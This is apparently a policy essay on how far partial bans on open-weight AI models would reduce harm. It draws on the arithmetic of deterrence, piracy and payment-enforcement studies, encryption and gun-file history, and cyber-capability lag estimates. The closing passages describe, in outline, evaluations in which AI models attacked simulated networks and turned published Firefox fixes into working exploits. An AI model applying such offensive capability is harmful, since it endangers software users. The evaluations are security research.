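For harm that adds up over users, let *N* be the number of people who would like to do something harmful, *q* the share who persist despite the rule, and *h* the harm that each of them does. The total harm is

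H = N × q × h

Suppose a million people each consider making one fake sexual image of somebody they know. If half of them do, they make 500,000 images. If a rule reduces that share to 5%, they make 50,000. The rule has cut *q* by 90%, and therefore *H* by 90%, even though 50,000 people evaded it.

The model's accuracy depends on *q*, which has to include everyone who persists by any route. Suppose that 90% of users abandon a banned AI model, but two-thirds of them switch to another that works just as well. The ban would reduce the harm by only 30%, even though the banned model lost 90% of its users. The harm per person can also vary. If the most active tenth of users make half of the images and all of them persist, the harm falls by only half even if everyone else stops.

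A single catastrophe requires a different calculation. Suppose that *M* people still have access to a model and try to use it to start a pandemic, and that one success is enough. Each succeeds with probability *p*, so each fails with probability 1 − *p*. If their attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *M* times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

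P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

Now suppose that a rule removes 90% of these people, leaving 100 out of 1,000.

| Chance that each person succeeds | Expected successes, before and after | Chance of at least one success with 1,000 people | Chance of at least one success with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1, then 0.1 | About 63% | About 10% |
| 1% | 10, then 1 | Almost 100% | About 63% |
| 5% | 50, then 5 | Almost 100% | About 99.4% |

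The rule stops the same number of people in every row, and it always reduces the expected number of successes by 90%. In the top row, this makes the catastrophe much less likely. In the bottom row, it makes almost no difference, because five successes are still expected under the rule and at least one is nearly certain. The rule would have to stop all but two of the thousand people to bring that probability down to about 10%.

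Partial enforcement still helps in the bottom row if each success does separate damage, since five attacks are much better than fifty. It may also delay the first success. When each attempt has a 5% chance, the first success comes on average at the twentieth attempt. If people each made one attempt, spread evenly over a year, the twentieth would come after about a week with 1,000 people and about ten weeks with 100. Nine extra weeks could be valuable to people preparing a vaccine or repairing software, but they would make little difference if nobody were working on a defence.

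### When the people who remain are the most capable

Both calculations of *P* assume that the people the rule stops are as capable as the people it doesn't. This simplifies the arithmetic but is often implausible. Kerr's distinction between the public and dedicated wrongdoers suggests that a modest obstacle will mainly stop people who were not trying very hard, and who may have had little chance of success anyway.

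Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people are amateurs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the other 100 are experts, each with a nine in 1,000 chance. The probability of at least one success is about 63%, as in the top row of the table. If the rule stops all the amateurs and none of the experts, the probability falls only to about 60%. When everyone was equally capable, stopping the same number of people reduced the probability to about 10%.

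A government that counted downloads would get the same number in both cases. To know whether the rule had reduced the danger, it would also have to know who had stopped downloading. Critics and supporters of bans on open-weight models disagree about who would stop.

Determination and skill do not always go together, though. A professional biologist has a career to lose and may be easier to deter than an incompetent fanatic. A rule can also reduce *p* for the people it doesn't deter, for example by leaving them with an older model or less computing power. If the rule also cut the chance from 5% to 0.5% for each of the 100 people in the bottom row of the table, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from about 99.4% to about 39%.

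The attempts are also not really independent. If a model gives everyone the same wrong instructions, they may all fail together, and if one person publishes a method that works, many others may succeed. Using the formula to estimate the likelihood of a real catastrophe would require evidence on these points and on the value of *p*. But the formula can show that the percentage of people a rule deters is by itself a poor measure of the risk.

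### Harms that partial enforcement suits

Partial enforcement is well suited to mass sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people). Many people who might make them are probably acting on impulse with an easy tool, and might not bother if they had to install a model themselves. Each person who gives up may spare someone. Some determined users will continue, and a few may produce images for others, but anyone who sells images to strangers has to advertise and collect payment, which makes the seller easier to catch.

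Ordinary fraud is a mixed case. Its harm also adds up, so stopping some of it is worthwhile even if the rest continues. But fraudsters do it for a living, so they are more likely to persist than someone acting on impulse, and a few of them can do great harm with automated tools. Lessig cites a 2003 test in which spammers found an unprotected mail server within ten hours and had sent more than 3.3 million messages through it within 66 hours. A rule that stopped nine out of ten fraudsters might therefore prevent much less than nine-tenths of the fraud. But a measure that makes each attempt more expensive can make some schemes unprofitable, even if it doesn't stop anyone completely.

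Attacks on computer systems can be of either kind. The harm from ordinary break-ins adds up much as it does with fraud, so reducing their number is useful in itself. An attack that shut down a country's electricity supply would be closer to the pandemic, because preventing most attempts would help little if one succeeded.

Partial enforcement may still help against catastrophes of that kind as long as even capable people are very unlikely to succeed in causing one. But a better model could increase their chances. A restriction that used to prevent most of the risk could then prevent almost none of it, even if it deterred just as many people.

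## What enforcement against websites, payments and users achieved

Economists have measured how many people give up when enforcement makes something harder to get. Most of their evidence concerns copyright, because film and music companies keep good sales records. The better studies use a difference-in-differences design, which compares people or countries that used a pirate site heavily before it closed with others that used it little or not at all. A simple comparison of sales before and after the closure would also pick up other changes, such as the Christmas jump in film sales and the growth of streaming that was already under way. If sales in the two groups rose and fell together before the closure and diverged just after it, the closure is the likely cause.

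### Closing and blocking pirate sites

Napster, the music industry's first big opponent, was easy to shut down. The service, which appeared in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers, but they found the songs through an index on Napster's own servers. The record companies sued, and Napster closed the service in July 2001. Later programs such as Grokster needed no central index. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that Grokster could be liable for encouraging infringement, and the company soon closed, but by then people had many other ways to share files. Danaher and Smith (2014) note in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that worldwide revenue from recorded music halved in the ten years after Napster appeared, but add that this does not prove piracy was the cause.

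Danaher and Smith studied a much bigger closure, the US Department of Justice's shutdown of Megaupload on 19 January 2012. Users stored files on the site and shared links to them. It held 25 petabytes of data, much of it pirated film, and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. Danaher and Smith obtained major studios' weekly digital sales and rentals in twelve countries and calculated what share of each country's internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site in December 2011. The share ranged from under 2% in the United States to 17% in Spain. If the closure led people to buy or rent films legally, sales should have grown most where Megaupload had been most popular.

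After the shutdown, sales rose more in countries where more internet users had visited Megaupload, by a further 2.5% to 3.3% for each extra percentage point of users. Across the twelve countries, the studios' digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been, and the effect showed no clear sign of fading. Danaher and Smith ran the same test on the following winter, when there was no shutdown, and found no such pattern.

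The effect looks much smaller when compared with the number of users. About 24 million people in the twelve countries had visited the two sites in December. The closure produced roughly 15,000 to 19,000 extra sales and 39,000 to 47,000 extra rentals a week, or about one sale or rental a month for every hundred visitors. Some people will have bought DVDs or films from other studios, but most of Megaupload's users evidently did not become regular customers. They may have pirated films elsewhere or watched fewer of them, and we cannot tell which from sales figures.

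Closing Megaupload took its files off the internet. A court order to block a website leaves the files online but requires internet providers to stop connecting their customers to the site. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking in the United Kingdom, where the court orders bound six providers with 98% of the market. Because the blocks applied nationwide, the study compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. The data came from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. The company provided individual records for 24,620 people for 2014, but would release only averages for ten groups of users for the two earlier rounds.

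| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | 19 | 53 |
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Up for torrent sites | Down for file-storage sites, no fall for torrent sites | Down |
| Visits to VPN sites | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Use of paid streaming by people who had used the blocked sites | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

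(A torrent site helps people find files on one another's computers. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make a user appear to be in another country.)

The 2012 block kept most people off The Pirate Bay. The site's heaviest users cut their visits from 231 a month to 12, but their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 a month to 103. This is an example of displacement, the movement of a restricted activity to another site, tool or country. The extra visits replaced only about a tenth of the lost ones. These users may have pirated less, downloaded more on each visit, or moved to copies of The Pirate Bay that the researchers did not track. The block clearly failed to make them pay for films.

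The later blocks modestly increased the use of paid streaming services. After the 2014 round, people who had used the blocked sites visited these services an average of 2.4 times a month. The blocks accounted for 0.16 to 0.25 visits a month in that average, or about one extra film or evening of television every four to six months. They also made people without a subscription 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to take one out. Danaher and colleagues calculate that these small changes added up to around a million extra streaming sessions a month across Great Britain.

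Blocking many sites worked better than blocking one, perhaps because people concluded that the authorities were getting serious about piracy, or perhaps because films became harder to find. The 2013 results favour the second explanation. Fear of enforcement should have reduced every kind of piracy, but visits fell only at file-storage sites, and the courts had just blocked several sites that listed links to files held there. People who had relied on those lists would have had to find new ones and learn to trust them, and a legal service was less trouble.

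The growing familiarity of legal streaming may also help explain the difference between 2012 and the later rounds. Netflix had launched in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block, and few people in the sample used paid streaming. By late 2013, people who gave up piracy had a better-known legal service to turn to. Danaher and colleagues mention the launch as a complication in the 2012 data, but it may also explain part of their main result.

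Other studies they review fit their account better than this rival one. After the German authorities shut Kino.to, a site that listed links to pirated films held elsewhere, users went to other pirate sites, new ones opened, and legal viewing did not increase. Dutch internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, but this had no lasting effect on total piracy. When a private firm got pirated e-books removed from websites and search results, sales of those titles rose by 15%. Enforcement raised sales when it removed the files or many of the routes to them, and failed when it closed one popular route.

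The British study followed people for only three months after each round of blocking, so it may have missed those who found new pirate sites later. Its academic centre also receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, though the funders had no control over the research. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, about a 2024 study by some of the same researchers, Danaher says that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. The finding that the 2012 block failed, which the film industry is unlikely to have welcomed, is some evidence of that independence.

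### Threatening the users

Copyright owners can also take legal action against people who share files. A Swedish law that took effect on 1 April 2009 let them obtain the personal details of suspected infringers. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had made no such change. In its first six months, the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36%. File sharing presumably fell by more than 16%, since it was only part of that traffic.

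After those six months the effects disappeared almost completely. Adermon and Liang think weak enforcement was the cause. According to TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014), courts convicted only a handful of file sharers in the first few years, while hundreds of thousands of people took steps to avoid detection. Swedes had apparently responded to the risk they expected, and then learned how small it was. Only the increase in digital music sales lasted, and this may have been because some people who began buying music online for fear of the law found that they liked it.

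Under a French law, internet subscribers received a warning for each of their first two piracy offences and risked a penalty, such as losing internet access, for the third. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, by Danaher, Smith and colleagues, compared French iTunes sales with those in other European countries. It found that growing public awareness of the law raised sales by 22% to 25%, with the largest gains in the most pirated genres. This pattern makes it less likely that an unrelated boom in French music sales explains the increase. The evidence for films is weaker, since a later study of similar laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue.

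Threats seem to have changed behaviour at least as much as blocking did, per person affected, but they depend on users believing they could be caught. File sharers are exposed because their computers offer files to strangers, who may be working for a record company. People who offer a banned model's weights to others would also be exposed, but people who only run the model privately would not.

### Cutting off payment

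A seller of counterfeit pills who loses a web address can buy another within minutes for a few dollars. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why losing a bank is far worse. When a customer pays by card, the seller's bank collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa, and is liable if the customer disputes the charge. Few banks want clients who sell counterfeit medicine, and those that accept them often hold back a tenth of the revenue for three to six months as security. A seller whose bank closes the account can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and need weeks to find another bank.

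The same research group had earlier made 76 purchases from sites advertised in spam and traced the payments. Just three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam in that study.

The banks that served these sellers were in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and Mauritius, where an American trademark owner could expect little help from the courts, but they all needed Visa. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that the card networks' contracts with banks forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. A trademark owner could therefore make a test purchase, identify the seller's bank and complain to the network, which warned the bank that it might be fined. This is the indirect enforcement that Goldsmith had described, except that it relied on a private contract instead of a statute and affected banks that American law could not easily reach.

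From late 2011, trademark owners used this procedure on a large scale. Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues completed 429 purchases from 40 sales operations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. They also obtained records of which sellers' accounts had drawn complaints. Nearly all of those accounts went out of use within 30 days. The next table shows what happened when the researchers tried to buy again from a seller whose account had gone out of use, with or without a complaint.

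| Next purchase from the same seller | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through at a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

A complaint usually forced the seller to change banks, which was expensive. Drug sellers were no more likely to stop completely after a complaint. Software sellers were twice as likely to do so, but this finding is based on only six accounts out of sixteen. The comparison is also rough, because accounts without a complaint may have closed under some other pressure, and some sellers had learned to refuse orders that looked like tests.

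The software sellers' own communications are better evidence that the complaints hurt them. One large software company had filed complaints against all of them at once and then against each new account they opened, so a bank that accepted such a client could expect trouble almost immediately. In November 2011, one operation told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A member of a Russian-language forum declared that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later reported that all the operations had closed, though two had survived by dropping the complaining company's products. That company then had no grounds for complaint, and the owners of the other brands did not take up the campaign.

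The drug trade, which was larger and more profitable and which trademark owners pursued less thoroughly, carried on, though one advertiser complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some sellers began to demand identity documents from new customers to keep out test buyers. This also drove away real customers, and one advertiser said only about 10% of orders were going through. Other sellers hid what they were selling from the banks. In 2010 sellers labelled close to 90% of drug payments correctly, but by mid-2012 they were mislabelling about 70%. This was risky because a bank that discovered it could close the account without waiting for a trademark owner to complain.

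Over the next few years, specialists took on this risk for them. A talk summary from USENIX (2016) describes payment processing services that were built to withstand complaints and had become essential to the profits of shops selling counterfeit goods. By then, payment pressure still imposed costs on sellers, but only as long as trademark owners kept making test purchases.

American law also targeted payments to restrict online gambling. In 2006 Congress prohibited gambling businesses from accepting most payments for unlawful online bets, and regulators later required banks and card networks to block them. PartyGaming, which ran the largest poker site and was listed on the London stock exchange, left the American market within weeks. Privately owned rivals such as PokerStars stayed and took over many of its customers. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars and two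 other companies, alleging that they had disguised bets as purchases from sham online shops. PokerStars then left too. The payment rule quickly drove out the company with the most to lose, but it took five years and a criminal case to remove the companies willing to defy it.

### Censorship in China

China's national filter, which blocks many foreign websites, began blocking Instagram on 29 September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. Half of the app's mainland users stopped using it, according to an account of a study of the block from the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports anti-censorship tools. The other half kept using Instagram through VPNs. Lantern, which makes one such tool, notes in its digest of the study that one VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a single day.

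The block backfired because the tools that got people back onto Instagram also unblocked other sites. People who had only wanted to share photographs could now reach Facebook, Twitter and politically sensitive Wikipedia pages that China had blocked for years, and use of those sites rose. The researchers called this a gateway effect. They expected it to be strongest when a government suddenly blocks something that people use habitually and cannot easily replace. Even so, half the users left Instagram. Whether the censors gained or lost depends on whether they cared more about limiting photographs of the protests in the short run or limiting the number of citizens with VPNs in the long run.

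In an experiment from 2015 to 2017, Chen and Yang (2019, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) randomly assigned Beijing university students either to continue under ordinary censorship or to receive free access to the uncensored internet. The experiment included 1,400 students, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any of the before-and-after comparisons.

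Free access by itself did little, since most students who received it did not look for political news. To encourage some of them to read it, Chen and Yang let them earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times. The payments ran for four months. After they ended, these students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had received only access, according to Lantern. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access. Reading uncensored news also had lasting effects on what students knew and believed.

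But the students passed on little of what they had learned to others. Chen and Yang concluded from a simple model, based on this finding and the low initial demand, that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the uncensored internet. This supports Bambauer's view, against Kerr's, that a censor can tolerate a lot of evasion. The finding comes from one unusually educated group in ordinary times, and may not hold in a crisis, when many people suddenly want the same information.

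Instagram's users were already in the habit of using it, while most of the students had never regularly read foreign news. Whether people rush to evade a block or ignore it can therefore depend on whether they had formed a habit before it came. If this carries over to open-weight models, a government would find it easier to keep people from a model they had never used than to take away one they had built into their daily work.

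### Why some effects lasted and others faded

Blocking The Pirate Bay left its users with many other pirate sites they already knew. The online trade in illegal drugs moved in a similar way. The FBI closed Silk Road, an anonymous online market, in October 2013. A successor with the same name opened the next month, and when police closed that one a year later, much of the trade moved to other markets.

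Open-weight models may be easier to replace than films. Someone who wants to see a particular film needs a copy of that film, but someone who wants help writing code can use any sufficiently capable model. If the United States banned only Kimi K3, users could switch to another Chinese model without seeking an illicit copy. If it banned every Chinese open-weight model, they would still have American ones such as Ergo.

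Good legal alternatives also made enforcement more effective, since people could still watch films without pirating them. Most users of open-weight models have legal alternatives too. A company that lost access to K3, for example, could pay for a hosted model instead. But someone who chose open weights to remove a model's safeguards has no lawful equivalent. The copyright studies are therefore a better guide to how ordinary users would respond to a ban than to how malicious users would.

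The effect of Sweden's law faded, apparently because few prosecutions followed, whereas the software company that complained about every new account kept its opponents from recovering. Even the encouraging results for films cover only a few months. That is a short time for a law, but AI models are replaced quickly. Moonshot replaced K3 after a hundred days, so a restriction that worked for only a few months might still cover most of the time in which a model was the best available for download.

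Payment pressure was powerful partly because so few banks were involved, and partly because those banks were slow and expensive to replace. A single Russian company had registered nearly 40% of the web addresses in the spam that the researchers analysed, but its withdrawal would have achieved little, because another company could have supplied new addresses the same day. A regulator's leverage over open-weight models therefore depends both on how few companies host or run most of them and on how quickly users could replace those companies.

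## Files that spread despite the law, and how model weights compare

People who pirate films have to find a working site each time, and a seller of counterfeit pills needs a bank for every sale. Regulators had a harder time when the forbidden thing was a file that people could keep and use without anyone's help. The best-known examples are an encryption program, two ways of unlocking films, and designs for printable guns. Each spread widely and no court could stop it, though the law still affected what companies were willing to sell.

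### Encryption software

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting messages and files. It soon reached computers abroad. American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. In 1993 the federal government began investigating whether Zimmermann had broken that law, and it dropped the case without charges in January 1996.

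By then people around the world were using PGP. Its supporters also found a lawful way to export new versions, because the rules covered software but not printed books. In 1997 they took the source code out of the United States in books totaling more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild a working program.

Lessig's account of Netscape and IBM suggests that the controls had more effect on companies. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States but only 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the foreign version had about 3 × 10²⁶ times fewer for an attacker to try. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, after years of complaints from companies that were losing foreign sales. Some browsers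 and websites still accepted the weak keys in 2015, when researchers showed how attackers could exploit them.

The weak keys were useful to an intelligence agency that wanted to read ordinary foreign traffic, even though careful criminals could use PGP.

### Two ways of unlocking films

Film studios scrambled their DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program he had written with two anonymous collaborators to remove the scrambling. The studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted the program, under an American law against distributing tools that break copy protection. In January 2000 a New York court ordered the magazine to take DeCSS down, and in August it also banned the magazine from linking to copies elsewhere.

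The magazine had argued that an order was futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Judge Lewis Kaplan admitted this troubled him, but he thought someone about to set fire to a pasture could not defend himself by pointing to a wildfire already burning towards it. Opponents then printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as haiku. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice, and in 2004 a California appeal court lifted a separate order based on trade secrets because the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret.

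DeCSS could no longer be suppressed, and anyone with a little skill could copy a DVD, but American companies still could not safely sell a product that did it because courts enforced the law against selling such tools. 321 Studios tried, and closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop. RealNetworks launched a copying program in 2008, but a judge halted sales within days, and the company abandoned the program in 2010.

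In February 2007 a member of an online forum found a 32-character number that could help unlock every film then on sale in HD DVD, a high-definition successor to the DVD. The consortium that managed the format's keys sent takedown demands to websites, including Digg, where users voted on news stories. Digg began deleting posts that contained the number on 1 May, and its users responded by filling the front page with it. That night Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting them. A Google search for the number found fewer than 10,000 pages on the afternoon of 1 May and nearly 300,000 the next morning.

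The consortium never sued Digg, but it did put a different key on new discs so that the leaked number could not unlock them. This worked poorly, because hobbyists found the next key at about the time the new discs reached the shops. Still, because the consortium controlled the discs, it could make a leaked number useless for future films without recalling any copies of the number. A model developer cannot disable released weights this way, because they work without anything further from the developer.

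### Gun designs and the printers that read them

Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol in May 2013. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the group to take them down under the same arms-export rules that had covered PGP. The group complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay and other sites.

In 2018 the State Department settled a lawsuit by Defense Distributed and agreed to let the group publish its files for 3D-printed guns. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. The group then began selling the files by post to American customers, which did not count as exporting them. Authority over most such files later passed to the Commerce Department, which still requires a licence to post many of them openly online. Meanwhile, hobbyists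 elsewhere had designed better guns. In 2020 a designer in Germany published the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that needs no commercial gun parts.

It is hard to tell how many guns the restrictions prevented. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) cites US Justice Department figures showing that police recovered and reported about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. But these figures do not separate printed guns from others, such as those assembled from kits.

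States have recently put more pressure on people who share and use the files. A 2025 California law made it a crime to knowingly help someone manufacture guns unlawfully, including with a 3D printer. In May 2026 New York banned distributing gun files, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files, Aims at 3D-Printers Capable of Using* (2026). The state also banned unlicensed people from possessing the files if they intend to make guns from them.

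New York's law will also forbid the sale of 3D printers that cannot block the printing of gun parts, except to buyers with firearms-industry licences. California enacted a similar requirement on 26 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 2047* gives the bill's text, which defines blocking technology as hardware or software that keeps a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked the file. Washington and Colorado have considered similar bills, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*.

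Neither requirement will take effect soon. ABC News reported in June that New York's would start in 2029, or later if experts decide the technology is not ready. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports that California's depends on an industry standard nobody has written yet and exempts existing printers. A company that sells shape-recognition software told ABC News that the method is mature. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said his group supports the laws but they are "not going to work", because criminals will alter the designs or print them elsewhere. There are already more than three million 3D printers in the world.

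The states have in effect conceded that they cannot remove the files. They hope instead to control the printers that companies sell, and their rule will reach more people as old printers wear out and are replaced. A comparable rule for AI would apply to the processors that run models.

### The LLaMA leak

The first comparable case for a language model began in February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, four models with up to 65 billion weights each. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to all four models on the message board 4chan. The files totalled about 220 gigabytes.

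Meta responded with copyright takedown notices. In March the code-sharing site GitHub removed a script that downloaded LLaMA from an unofficial source, but the model files remained easy to find. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had got the smallest model running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had announced a version that they had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions. Muffett took this leak as the point where AI began to repeat the Unix story.

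The licence still constrained people who wanted to work openly. The university researchers who made Vicuna, a popular derivative model, at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to get the original weights elsewhere. Other groups trained substitutes that businesses could lawfully use. In July Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and the leaked files lost most of their importance.

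The spread of LLaMA is weak evidence about how a government ban would work. Meta was protecting its copyright in a model it had already offered to many researchers, and it had little reason to pursue individual users. But the episode does show that volunteers can share hundreds of gigabytes of data.

### How weights differ from a website and a small file

Websites, small files and large sets of weights differ in ways that change what a regulator can do about each.

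| | Website | Small leaked file | Large set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a continuing service | On every visit | None | None for someone with the hardware; otherwise a cloud company or inference provider |
| Size | Visitors load a page at a time | 16 bytes for the HD DVD key; usually at most some megabytes for programs and gun designs | 220 gigabytes for LLaMA; 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3 |
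| Equipment needed | Any phone or computer | An ordinary computer, plus a printer for a gun | From a laptop for small models to specialised machines for the largest |
| Can a user change the copy? | No, only the operator can change the site | A key stops working if altered; programs and designs can be improved | Yes, including by removing safeguards |
| Does it lose value with age? | Often, if nobody updates it | A key does when new discs replace it; a gun design hardly does | It looks worse beside newer models but keeps its abilities |

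A government's ability to shut off a model depends most on whether people use it through a hosted service. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the US Commerce Department cut off access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, and both went down worldwide for 18 days. The day after the cutoff, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. No government could have switched off the downloaded copies of that model.

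Large AI models are harder to share and run than the files in the earlier cases, which helps regulators. Digg's users could defy the takedown demands by typing a 32-character key. Kimi K3 is about a hundred billion times larger than that key, and takes about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits a second. PGP's supporters could export it in print, but printing K3 would take more than 500 million pages. People who want to share K3 have to rely on a model host or on volunteers who keep the full files online, and anyone who wants to use it needs equipment that can run it. These obstacles may deter casual users, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford to overcome them.

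People who hold a copy of a model benefit from being able to change it, because further training can make it more capable than it was at release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, which appeared in August, on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.2 was already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried something similar.

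### Stock and flow

A government can do little about the copies of models that people already hold, except where those people depend on companies. But somebody has to train each better model and then decide to publish it, and a regulator with authority over that developer can act before the model is published.

The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out were such an opportunity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced in August that it would delay publishing the weights while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use it. China's government could have demanded a longer delay or stopped the release.

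Suppose every developer stopped publishing weights when the best open-weight model was three months behind the best closed one. If closed models kept improving at the same pace, and nobody improved the downloaded copies, the best open-weight model would be fifteen months behind a year later. It would still work as well as before, but its users would have missed a year of progress. In practice, a single capable developer that kept publishing could prevent most of the added lag.

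The flow of new models is easier to control than the flow of gun designs, because a hobbyist can improve a gun design at home. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says its author feared in 2016 that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who had them become a leading laboratory. It argues that people today can use an open-weight model but cannot improve on it. GLM-5.3 is some evidence that this claim is too strong, although its developer, Z.ai, is not a typical user. Adding skills to an old model costs much less than training a new one, but someone who does only that is less likely to keep up with the best laboratories for long.

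New releases can also make the most widely used models safer. Hedlin hopes American developers will invent hard-to-remove safeguards and spread them through new models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how much time a government has to prepare before a new capability becomes available in open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) arrived at its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to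 ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

A lag of months can still mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models on the same simulated network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code, while the best models achieved it in about 20. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations.

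Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI found a cyber lag of six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The lag looks longer than in AISI's estimate, but Epoch AI counted to October. It would be about five months if counted to late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were released. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

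Estimates of the lag in overall ability vary more. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla found about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind. In Raschka's December comparison, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

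The choice of tests explains some of the variation. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one public test of finding known security flaws. A government that relied on public scores might therefore think it had less time than it did.

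AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a weaker but cheaper model can afford more attempts, though these help only if the model can succeed.

### Whether an old copy becomes less dangerous

An old copy of a model keeps its abilities, but it may become less dangerous as its targets change. This argument is strongest for software, because defenders can find and fix the flaws that the model would exploit. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, arrived about five months after Mythos.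 Mozilla alone fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Yet GLM-5.3 later produced working attacks on versions of Firefox newer than itself. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, describes how the model took advantage of the fact that Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before users receive it. The model read the fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments.

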